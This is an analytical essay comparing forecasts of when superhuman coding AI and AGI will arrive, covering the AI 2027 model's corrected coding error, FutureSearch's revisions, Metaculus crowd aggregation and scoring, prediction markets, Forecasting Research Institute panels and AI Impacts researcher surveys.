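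No other professional forecasting team seems to have published a date for the superhuman coder. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that Samotsvety gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, but that is a general forecast for a different event. It also would not be a fully independent check, because Lifland is one of Samotsvety's leaders.

### Errors and corrections

The AI 2027 team had offered to pay people who found mistakes, and it paid two critics of the model $500 each. One was Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led Lifland to revise both models in May 2025. The most important change was to diminishing returns. Each doubling of research effort now produced the same amount of progress, so extra AI labour helped less than before. This moved the median 13 months later in the simpler model and 8 months later in the detailed one.

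Lifland also changed when faster-than-exponential growth could begin. The old version set this at the start of each run, while in the new one the chance of it beginning rose as time horizons got longer. This change moved the simpler model's median five months later and hardly affected the detailed model's. The whole revision, including some smaller changes, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the detailed model's from December 2028 to March 2030. In the detailed model, 2027 and 2028 were now about equally likely.

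The second critic, a blogger who writes as titotal, published a long critique in June that called the timeline models "bad". Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They rejected most of the objections, but one had exposed an error in the code.

titotal had run the model backwards to see what it implied about the past. AI assistance came out as a multiplier below 1 for earlier years, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down.

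The error was in how the multiplier grew between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. Lifland had meant the speedup itself, which is the multiplier minus 1, to grow by a constant factor. He thought it about as hard to get from a 10% speedup to 20% as from 100% to 200%. The code applied the constant factor to the whole multiplier instead. With a starting value of 1.1 and a final value of 8.5, the two versions give very different results halfway through:

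- As intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- As coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The simulation therefore overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the middle years. Correcting this error alone moves the simpler model's median nine months later. With the May changes as well, the median moves from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls from about 55% to about 30%.

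That is a large change for a forecast whose published median was just over two years away. Readers who took the model's output at face value were misled most. The change matters less for Lifland's own view, because his all-things-considered median in April was already 2030. He had expected the factors he left out of the model to cause delays more often than not, and the corrections moved the simpler model's forecast to about where his judgement was.

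The correction does little to settle the disagreement with FutureSearch. FutureSearch used the same code, so the error presumably made its 2032 date too early as well.

titotal's objection to the shape of the growth curve is harder to resolve. Because shrinking doubling times always add up to 45 months, the model with this curve reaches an infinite time horizon on the same date whether AI starts from 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable and not simply as time passes. This deals with the nanoseconds, but it takes for granted that doublings do get easier.

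Lifland admitted that the case for this had been underdeveloped in April, but after working on it he concluded that 45% had been too low. He had two main arguments. First, an AI better than people at every coding task should succeed however long the task takes a person, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. Second, long projects have more in common with one another than short tasks do. A two-year project requires much the same planning and correcting of mistakes as a one-year project, while two short tasks may need entirely different specialist knowledge.

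The first argument shows at most that growth must speed up eventually, but a forecast for 2027 requires it to speed up soon. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he worked out what that implied, he found that his curve sped up too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept it because he could not find a better one that was equally simple.

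titotal also showed that several curves with very different futures fit METR's past data about equally well. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this completely, and said that it would have fitted in on their own blog. Their defence was that people have to make plans on some view of AI's future, and a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They added a disclaimer to the supplement saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

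Lifland and Kokotajlo also basically agreed with titotal's criticism of the RE-Bench step, that there was no point in fitting a curve to the benchmark and then letting forecasters enter their own dates. They blamed a lack of time, and their next model had no RE-Bench step. FutureSearch and the authors had agreed most closely on this step, so their agreement there is weak evidence.

Another complaint was about the time-horizon chart on the AI 2027 website, which many readers took to be the model's output. It was a simplified illustration, and it had its own coding error. The authors apologised, but pointed out that the chart showed faster growth in 2025 than a typical run of the model that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027. When they compared new AI releases with the chart, they had therefore been holding the scenario to a stricter standard than the model implied.

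A third-party review, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed titotal's work but criticized it for demanding too close a fit to past data in several places. That criticism is reasonable where the data are few and noisy. But titotal found a nine-month error by checking the model against past data, and Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged that they would have caught it if they had run the same check before publishing.

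### FutureSearch's later forecasts

Six months after AI 2027 was published, FutureSearch thought events slightly favoured its own longer forecast. The scenario requires a leading company to put most of its resources into AI for its own research. Schwarz, in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), found only Anthropic clearly concentrating on this. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its Sora video app, and xAI and Meta were busy with chatbots and companions. Schwarz argued that Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down for safety reasons, which made a fast takeoff less likely. The other forecasters had also moved their dates later. Even so, Schwarz's personal forecast was already earlier than FutureSearch's median.

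In April 2026 Schwarz moved the date for the superhuman coder from 2032, FutureSearch's within-model date, to 2031. The change is larger when measured from FutureSearch's all-things-considered median of November 2033. The revision was Schwarz's own, not a new estimate from the whole group.

METR's time horizon was by then doubling about every four months, but Schwarz gave more weight to how closely events resembled the scenario. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws without being trained specifically to hack, and the company let only about 40 organisations use it. The US government had also clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. Schwarz still thought the bottlenecks FutureSearch had predicted were real, but was less sure that they would slow development much.

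The resemblance is striking, but it is mostly in how companies and governments behave. It is little evidence about the technical gaps that made FutureSearch's original date late, such as working without feedback or getting many agents to cooperate. Schwarz did not publish new estimates for those gaps, so it isn't clear which now looked shorter.

By the summer of 2026 Schwarz had moved closer to the AI 2027 team's account of how AI progress would speed up. In an interview published as The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Schwarz called the story "generally correct" and said the past year had vindicated its central idea, that what matters most is how much AI helps researchers inside AI companies. Schwarz now saw Anthropic's heavy use of its own AI as evidence for that idea, after seeing it in October as a reason to expect a slower takeoff.

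Schwarz described the forecast as "roughly stable", with something like superintelligence around 2031. Taken literally, this is earlier than the April forecast, which had only the superhuman coder arriving in 2031. But Schwarz was speaking in response to a broad question about 2029 and presented the forecast as unchanged, so this was probably a looser description of the same date.

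## Metaculus and other open crowds

FutureSearch's forecasters used Lifland's model, so their dates are weak evidence on whether the model was sound. Metaculus forecasters volunteered and don't work from a shared model or set of milestones. About 1,900 of them have forecast when AGI, as the site defines it, will arrive. In July 2026 their combined median was November 2030, more than two years earlier than the February median.

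### How the forecasts become one date

On a yes-or-no question, each forecaster enters a probability, and Metaculus publishes the median, giving more weight to recent forecasts. On a date question, each forecaster builds a probability curve over the possible dates from up to five overlapping humps. Metaculus merges the curves, again giving more weight to recent ones, and reports the median and the dates by which the cumulative probability reaches 25% and 75%. It excludes bots' forecasts by default.

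Metaculus gives newer forecasts much more weight than older ones. It numbers forecasters from the oldest forecast (n = 1) to the newest and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasts standing, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight and the newest 190 carry nine-tenths, so the combined forecast depends mostly on a small fraction of the forecasters.

This stops forecasts made in 2020 from holding back the estimate, but it also lets the median jump when a few dozen people join, even if nobody changes their mind. During 2026 the rounded number of forecasters on the "weakly general" question rose from 1,700 to 1,800. If none of the existing forecasters updated, a hundred newcomers would carry about 70% of the weight.

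### What a forecaster can win

Metaculus pays cash prizes in some tournaments, but on an ordinary question forecasters compete for scores and leaderboard places. For a date question, the site bases the score on the natural logarithm of the probability density a forecaster had put on the date the event happened. This rule rewards forecasters for entering the probabilities they believe. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who thinks a die has a 17% chance of landing on six gets the best average score by entering 17%, and does worse by entering 5% or 30%.

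The Peer score then compares each forecaster with the others by averaging the differences between their logarithms and multiplying by 100, or by 50 on a date question. Someone who put twice as much probability density on the right date as everyone else would earn 50 × ln 2, or about 35 points.

They would earn that much only if they held the lead for the whole time the question was scheduled to stay open. Metaculus averages scores over that period and counts the time after an early resolution as zero, because otherwise people could gain by exaggerating the chance of an early event and correcting themselves later. If a question is due to stay open for 40 years and AGI arrives after ten, a forecaster who had that twofold lead for all ten years gets about 9 points, and one who joined with the same lead in the tenth year gets less than 1.

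A careful AGI forecast therefore earns a small reward, probably years from now, while the same time spent forecasting next month's elections would earn one much sooner. Forecasters who expect AGI to upend society have even less reason to care about their leaderboard rank afterwards. They can also easily copy the crowd. Metaculus acknowledges that a forecaster could get decent scores by repeating the crowd's estimate, and it initially hides that estimate on many tournament questions, but the crowd's date for AGI has been visible for years.

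### The dates since 2020

In 2020 the median forecast put AGI about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, gives the figures for the next few years on both AGI questions. The brackets in the table show the dates by which the crowd gave AGI a 25% and a 75% chance of arriving.

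| When | Weakly general AI | AGI (four conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 (25% by 2027) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Early 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) |
| July 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

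The earliest figures deserve little weight, since the weakly general question started with only about 20 forecasters. Most of the drop came between spring 2022 and spring 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The AGI median had already reached 2031 by spring 2023, two years before AI 2027 came out, so the scenario can't have caused the drop.

In December 2024 the median was still 2031. During 2025 it moved two years later, as did the date by which the crowd gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving, from 2027 to 2029. In the first half of 2026 the median moved more than two years earlier. The 75% date moved almost five years earlier and the 25% date only one, as the crowd mainly reduced the probability it gave to AGI arriving in the late 2030s or beyond. The July median predates GPT-6 Astra's launch in September, so it doesn't reflect the crowd's reaction to that model.

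In spring 2023, the crowd's median forecast on the weakly general AI question was January 2026. After that month passed, the median was again more than two years away. AI had improved enormously in between, so the question's wording probably explains much of the delay. Few developers have any reason to meet its conditions, such as entering an old chatbot contest or keeping SAT papers out of their training data.

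The site's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the median forecast of 357 Metaculus users, superintelligence arrives 28 months after weakly general AI, with a 25% chance that it takes less than 8.5 months. Counting 28 months from September 2027, the site's median for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before its median for AGI. Adding medians is crude, and different people answered the two questions, but superintelligence should not come before AGI. Perhaps many forecasters treat the AGI question as mostly about robots because of its model-car requirement, or perhaps they have never compared their answers. A group of 35 forecasters expects the world economy to be growing by about 7% a year five years after AGI. That would be very fast, but it seems too slow for the world AI 2027 describes.

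### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Confident traders can influence the price more by staking more. This made little difference to the AGI date in April 2025, when Manifold's play-money market and the Metaculus forecast both had a median of 2031 and a peak around the end of 2027. The crowd's modal date was therefore roughly 2027, as in AI 2027, but for a different event.

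*Forecasting AGI* compares Metaculus with another set of Manifold markets, one for each coming year, which define AGI loosely as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. It describes this definition as more subjective but closer to what AGI means. But traders also have to guess how someone will apply it.

Betting real money would not necessarily make prices for distant dates more accurate. Suppose a share that pays $1 if there is no AGI by the end of 2035 costs 80 cents at the end of 2026. A trader certain that AGI won't come by then can make 25% over nine years, or about 2.5% a year. Many savings accounts have paid more than that, so the trader has little reason to correct the price.

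FutureSearch forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, not AGI, and nobody knows which of the two it expected first. In April 2025 its model gave a median of January 2032, within about a year of the two crowds' medians, which made Lifland's dates look somewhat early and FutureSearch's look like the consensus. In early 2026 the crowd's median was a year later than FutureSearch's, but by July it was slightly earlier than Schwarz's revised date of 2031.

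### The FutureSearch tracker

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasts by 13 individuals, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself from 2023 to April 2026. It includes people who had published at least two precise forecasts, each with a range. The event being forecast is roughly when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely.

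Most of the forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus crowd, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their forecasts later. Only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their forecast earlier.

The 15 forecasts are far from independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, who supply a third of the entries, all worked on AI 2027 or its supplements. The other forecasters follow the same model releases and METR measurements. FutureSearch also pointed out that people who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, but admitted having a fair idea that its own forecast would move earlier. If others felt the same, the dates they published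 in April 2026 were already too late by their own reasoning.

### What the crowd adds

Averaging works because people's errors tend to cancel out, unless the whole group is wrong in the same direction. The results are good on short-term questions. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports an average squared error (the Brier score) of 0.108 for the crowd, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

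With AGI, shared error is a more serious worry. Anyone can join, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who do are unusually interested in AI, which would tend to make the crowd's dates too early. The figures from 2022 are some evidence against a large effect. The crowd's median that spring was 2057. The 33 superforecasters surveyed that year gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2047, so their median must have been later than that and may have been close to the crowd's. The crowd's dates then moved decades earlier when ChatGPT arrived. Nobody has published a later forecast from those superforecasters on the same definition, so we can't tell whether their dates moved too.

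The crowd's record, like the superforecasters', comes from questions that resolve soon and may not carry over to distant ones. Even short-term forecasts about AI seem to require more than general forecasting skill. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), superforecasters with excellent records on geopolitics underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did.

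There is little sign that the crowd copied AI 2027's headline year. If many forecasters had adopted it, the median should have moved to an earlier year after April 2025, but it moved to a later one. Forecasters could still have been following the authors' own medians, which moved in the same directions as the crowd's. In 2025, the crowd's median had already reached 2033 by October, before Kokotajlo and Lifland set out their later dates around the turn of the year, although they may have changed their minds well before that.

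In 2026, AI 2027's authors probably shortened their timelines before the Metaculus crowd did. They brought their medians for the Automated Coder forward by about a year and a half in early April. The crowd's AGI median was still 2033 in February and had come forward by more than two years by July. By then METR's faster doubling time and Anthropic's new models were public knowledge, so the crowd had good reason to update whether or not forecasters had read the authors' update.

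## Panels of superforecasters and AI experts

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its AGI dates may lean towards the views of people interested in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits its forecasters, which lets it compare superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, with AI experts. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters in its LEAP survey expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did.

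### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) lasted four months and ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some in AI and others in fields such as nuclear and biological risk. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages in which the forecasters worked in teams, revised their numbers and wrote down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

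The outcomes of forecasts for 2100 won't be known in time to award prizes. For the long-run questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives them a reason to think carefully, though it may also discourage unusual forecasts.

The groups forecast whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. They also forecast the date of "advanced AI", defined by a list of test conditions. The table gives each group's median answers, with 90% intervals for the dates.

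| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

Superforecasters and experts disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, and disagreed most about AI. But only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, and the AI experts' 9% is the median of just five answers. Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together, shrinking the spread of their answers on Bostrom by 42%. The AI experts' spread tripled, but in a group of five, one person changing their answer could have caused that.

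The teams that argued for earlier dates pointed to fast recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as they get more data and computing power. They also noted that other forecasts had been moving earlier, and that people who had long thought about the subject tended to expect AGI sooner. Their opponents thought this gave too much weight to the last few years, and that scaling might stop working, in which case AGI would need new breakthroughs. Someone also suggested that we might live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI.

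The question about advanced AI can be compared unusually closely with Metaculus forecasts because its conditions were close to those of the site's AGI question. The difference was that the system had to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play instead of assembling a model car. Hadshar considered this harder than Metaculus's weakly general AI and easier than its AGI. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians for those two events were 2028 and 2040, which by Hadshar's ranking would put advanced AI somewhere in between. The superforecasters put it in 2060, twenty years after the Metaculus date for AGI.

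Differences in definition make that gap look smaller than it was, so they can't explain it. The same is true of the comparison by 80,000 Hours, which treated answers apparently from these superforecasters as forecasts of AGI as Metaculus defines it. The superforecasters were forecasting an easier milestone, so they probably disagreed with Samotsvety by more than the 18 years between the two groups' dates.

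The Metaculus median for AGI was mid-2057 in spring 2022, 2040 at the end of October 2022 and October 2031 in spring 2023. About two-thirds of that shift happened before ChatGPT was released. The superforecasters had access to the same news during those months and still answered 2060.

Forecasters with good records do not all give late dates. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that by 2030 an AI would be able to pass a Turing test against a very capable person with expert advisers. The 1% forecast was for a different event, Bostrom affirming AGI, and Samotsvety had seen ChatGPT by then, but the gap is still very large for two groups of accomplished forecasters.

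### How much the question changed the answer

Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute sent the participants a follow-up survey, this time without team discussion or rewards for accuracy. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally deep transformation of the economy. The superforecasters' median forecast was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, compared with 25% for all experts and 20% for the AI experts.

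The superforecasters' tournament answers implied much higher chances. A straight line between their 2050 and 2100 figures gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2070, and they thought advanced AI would more likely than not exist by 2060. So one could report their forecast for 2070 as 13%, 42% or more than 50%, depending on the question.

Some of that is reasonable, since Bostrom might well affirm AGI before robots can replace plumbers. But other answers from the follow-up survey cannot all be right. The survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world economy is, in some year, at least 15% larger than in any previous year. The superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 but gave the same growth only a 3% chance by 2100. The AI experts gave 15% by 2070 and only 5% by 2100. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, so at least some people answered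 inconsistently.

An agree-or-disagree question had a similar effect. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The extra two years can hardly explain these gaps. Hadshar noticed that people generally gave later dates when asked directly about AGI than their indirect answers implied.

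The indirect evidence includes a model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, which estimates when someone could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. Transformative AI here means software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's own inputs gave an 8% chance that this much computing power would be attainable by 2030 and a 46% chance by 2050. When Hadshar replaced some of the inputs with the superforecasters' forecasts, the chances fell to about 3% and 20%. The resulting median for transformative AI was around 2080, while Cotra's own median, as of 2022, was 2040.

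Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of how much computing power the training would need, so the forty-year difference comes from other assumptions, mainly how quickly the superforecasters expected that much computing power to become affordable. Forecasts about chips and spending are more useful than another AGI date because people can check them within a few years.

The superforecasters were very sceptical about 2030 on every version of the question. Their longer-range forecasts are much less reliable, because the same people gave very different answers when the wording changed.

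### Who is on the LEAP panel

LEAP started with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged, and the Forecasting Research Institute weights their answers to match the US population. The experts include economists and policy researchers, so their median is not the view of people who build AI. Panelists answer new questions every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one round, which was about whether AI would speed up its own development.

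A panel's median forecast can hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes roughly half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower.

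Despite this spread, very few of the 2025 forecasts came close to the claims by heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent. One apparent exception turned out to be a misunderstanding.

### The scenario question

In its first round of questions, the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. This is close to what AI 2027 describes for late 2027. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and a "slow" scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant, a 28% chance, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post from November 2025.

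The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. It did not ask how likely each scenario was, so the figure of almost one in four for something like AI 2027 arriving three years late is not the panel's probability of that outcome. A probability that high would have put the panel surprisingly close to Lifland and Kokotajlo.

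A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), explained the difference with an election. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could easily be 80% or 90%, rather than 55%.

The share and the chance are equal if all the panelists always make the same choice. An expert might think there is a 23% chance that every panelist will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that none will, which makes both the average share and the chance of rapid progress 23%. Another expert might give the same answer while being certain that exactly 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", which leaves no chance of a majority. A third might expect "rapid" to get either a bare majority or no votes, in which case an average share of 23% means a 46% chance of a majority. The published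 figure is therefore compatible with any chance from 0 to 46% that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

Even this range holds only if panelists averaged over the possible outcomes. They may have given the single most likely share instead. The critic gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a particular volcano has erupted. Someone who puts the probability of an eruption at just over 50% could sensibly answer 100%.

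A co-author of the LEAP report defended the format in the comments, arguing that scenarios like these are too vague to score in the ordinary way, but that the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them well. That is a sensible reason to ask the question, but the answers still aren't probabilities of the scenarios. titotal, the blogger who had exposed the coding error in Lifland's model, also raised the issue with the institute. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the launch post, which now describe the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

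The critic also objected to the scenarios themselves, an objection the correction did not address. Even the "slow" scenario requires substantial progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints and write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. Some homes have robots that can make coffee and load the dishwasher. Panelists who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view, and reading three ambitious ones could have nudged everyone towards expecting more progress.

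The LEAP author replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists had objected that the slow scenario had already happened, while the critic called it nearly AGI, which shows how differently people judged the AI of 2025.

The slow scenario now looks modest on software. By May 2026 METR had measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours for the preview of Mythos. If its 50% horizon was about five times as long, as in METR's early figures, Mythos could complete half of the tasks that take a person 15 hours. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, but 15 hours is nearly double the task length in the scenario, and Mythos would have reached it more than four years before the scenario's date. The critic had a better case on robots, because in December 2025 the Metaculus crowd did not expect household robots of roughly this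 kind until mid-2032.

Small changes in how a survey presents a question can have huge effects on the answers. In an extreme case the institute published in 2023, people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The LEAP author argued that this was a special difficulty with very small probabilities. That seems right, but the institute has no second version of the scenario question, so we can't tell how much the wording affected the answers.

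### The 2026 dates for AGI

The institute's AGI question of April and May 2026 also depends on a vote, but forecasters answered it with probabilities. The superforecasters and the experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2047 for the superforecasters and 2050 for the experts, who gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

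Removing the condition as before moves the experts' median to about 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no comparable range for the superforecasters, but if their range is about as wide as the experts', the same calculation puts their median around 2054.

This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's answers, which can give the wrong date. Suppose three panelists answer 95% and 2035, 80% and 2050, and 60% and 2090. The medians are 80% and 2050, both from the second panelist, whose unconditional median might be 2057. Now suppose the second panelist answers 80% and 2090 and the third answers 60% and 2050. The medians are the same, but no panelist gave both answers. The second panelist does not reach even odds until after 2090. The third does so only after five-sixths of their conditional probability has accumulated, which is probably well after 2057. The calculation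 therefore works best if the people most confident of AGI this century also expect it soonest. That seems likely, but the published medians do not show it.

The institute had not asked LEAP for an AGI date before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. It had asked in 2025 how important AI would be by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On that scale, credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

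Nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters answered this question again. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from the level of credit cards in 2025 to the level of electricity in 2026. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Among the panelists, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

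In 2026, experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040 (24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10). But their AGI answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose, because a few very confident people can raise an average more than a median. Still, many experts seem to think AI could transform society before it outperforms professionals at nearly all desk work, or they may expect AGI to exist for some time before most of the panel acknowledges it.

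### Superforecasters and experts change places

In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but in 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts. This reversal does not show that experts have become more sceptical, because only nine AI experts dated advanced AI in 2022, while LEAP has hundreds of experts from a wider range of fields. LEAP's AGI is also probably harder to achieve, because the system has to cover every non-physical occupation.

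The superforecasters' date moved from 2060 to 2047, or to about 2054 without LEAP's condition, even though the later question asked about something more difficult, which makes the change more impressive. Their date is now three years earlier than the experts', a small difference given that the experts' own 25% and 75% dates are 26 years apart. Still, the gap between AI 2027 and the panel can no longer be explained by superforecasters being more conservative than AI experts.

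The superforecasters' lead is more striking on METR's time horizon because the dates are much closer. Their median for eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon, 2030, is hard to reconcile with their forecast for the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is about 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, but the experts' median date for that is at least three years later. Their answers imply that the doubling time would jump to about two and a half years. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling time of 10 to 20 months after 2026.

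Few panelists can have intended this, because people tend to answer such questions one at a time and the figures are medians from separate questions. Some may also have expected METR to run short of tasks long enough to measure an eight-hour horizon reliably. The experts' date came to look even later while the survey was still running. On 8 May METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, which nearly reached the experts' forecast for December. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it had been, it would pass eight hours around October 2026.

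Someone who expects software abilities to double every two and a half years has good reason to put AGI in the 2050s. If the experts did not mean to forecast such a slowdown, their AGI date may be later than their own view of the trend supports.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys cover only AI researchers. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21% of the 1,634 researchers contacted for the 2016 survey took part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the same questions and reached many more people.

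Each survey had two questions about human-level AI. One was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help, and the other was about machines that could fully automate every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
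| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between those two surveys. Both dates have moved, but the gap between them has never been less than 69 years.

*High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post about the discrepancy, offers several explanations. Researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations were not, so they may have allowed for wars and other disasters. The occupation question also had people consider particular jobs first, which can make full automation seem further away. Researchers may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or those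 asked about occupations may have given the date when employers would replace people, although the question was only about whether machines could do the work. The post's author did not know which explanation was right. The dates for tasks are more suitable for comparison with AI 2027, because it also assumes that no disaster interrupts progress.

The combined dates also depend on the statistical method. Each researcher supplies three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a continuous curve to each person's points and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, their average is 40% but their median is 20%. AI Impacts has reported averages, while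 the Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians, which may account for some of the difference between their dates.

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. In October 2025, Grace, in *FAQ*, was still describing the results as "coming soon". The title of the eventual report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also includes the phrase "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved earlier again. But the researchers answered before AI 2027 came out and before any of the LEAP forecasts.

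The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, with a median of 2047. Scott Alexander described AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance that things go at least that fast. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and the scenario's own team therefore differed by only about a factor of two on the chance of this happening by 2027, even though their medians were almost two decades apart.

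That 10% deserves little weight. In the version about occupations, the combined forecast did not reach 10% until 2037. The figure is also an average, so it shows little about what a typical researcher believed. If one researcher in ten had been certain of human-level AI by 2027 and the other nine had given it no chance, the average would have been the same.

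## AI speeding up AI research: forecasts and a measurement

Much of the gap between AI 2027's forecast and the LEAP panel's may come from AI 2027's assumption that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. In its scenario, AI first takes over the coding and then accelerates the research, so superintelligence arrives only nine months after the superhuman coder. A forecaster who doubts this speedup will get much later dates from the same benchmark results.

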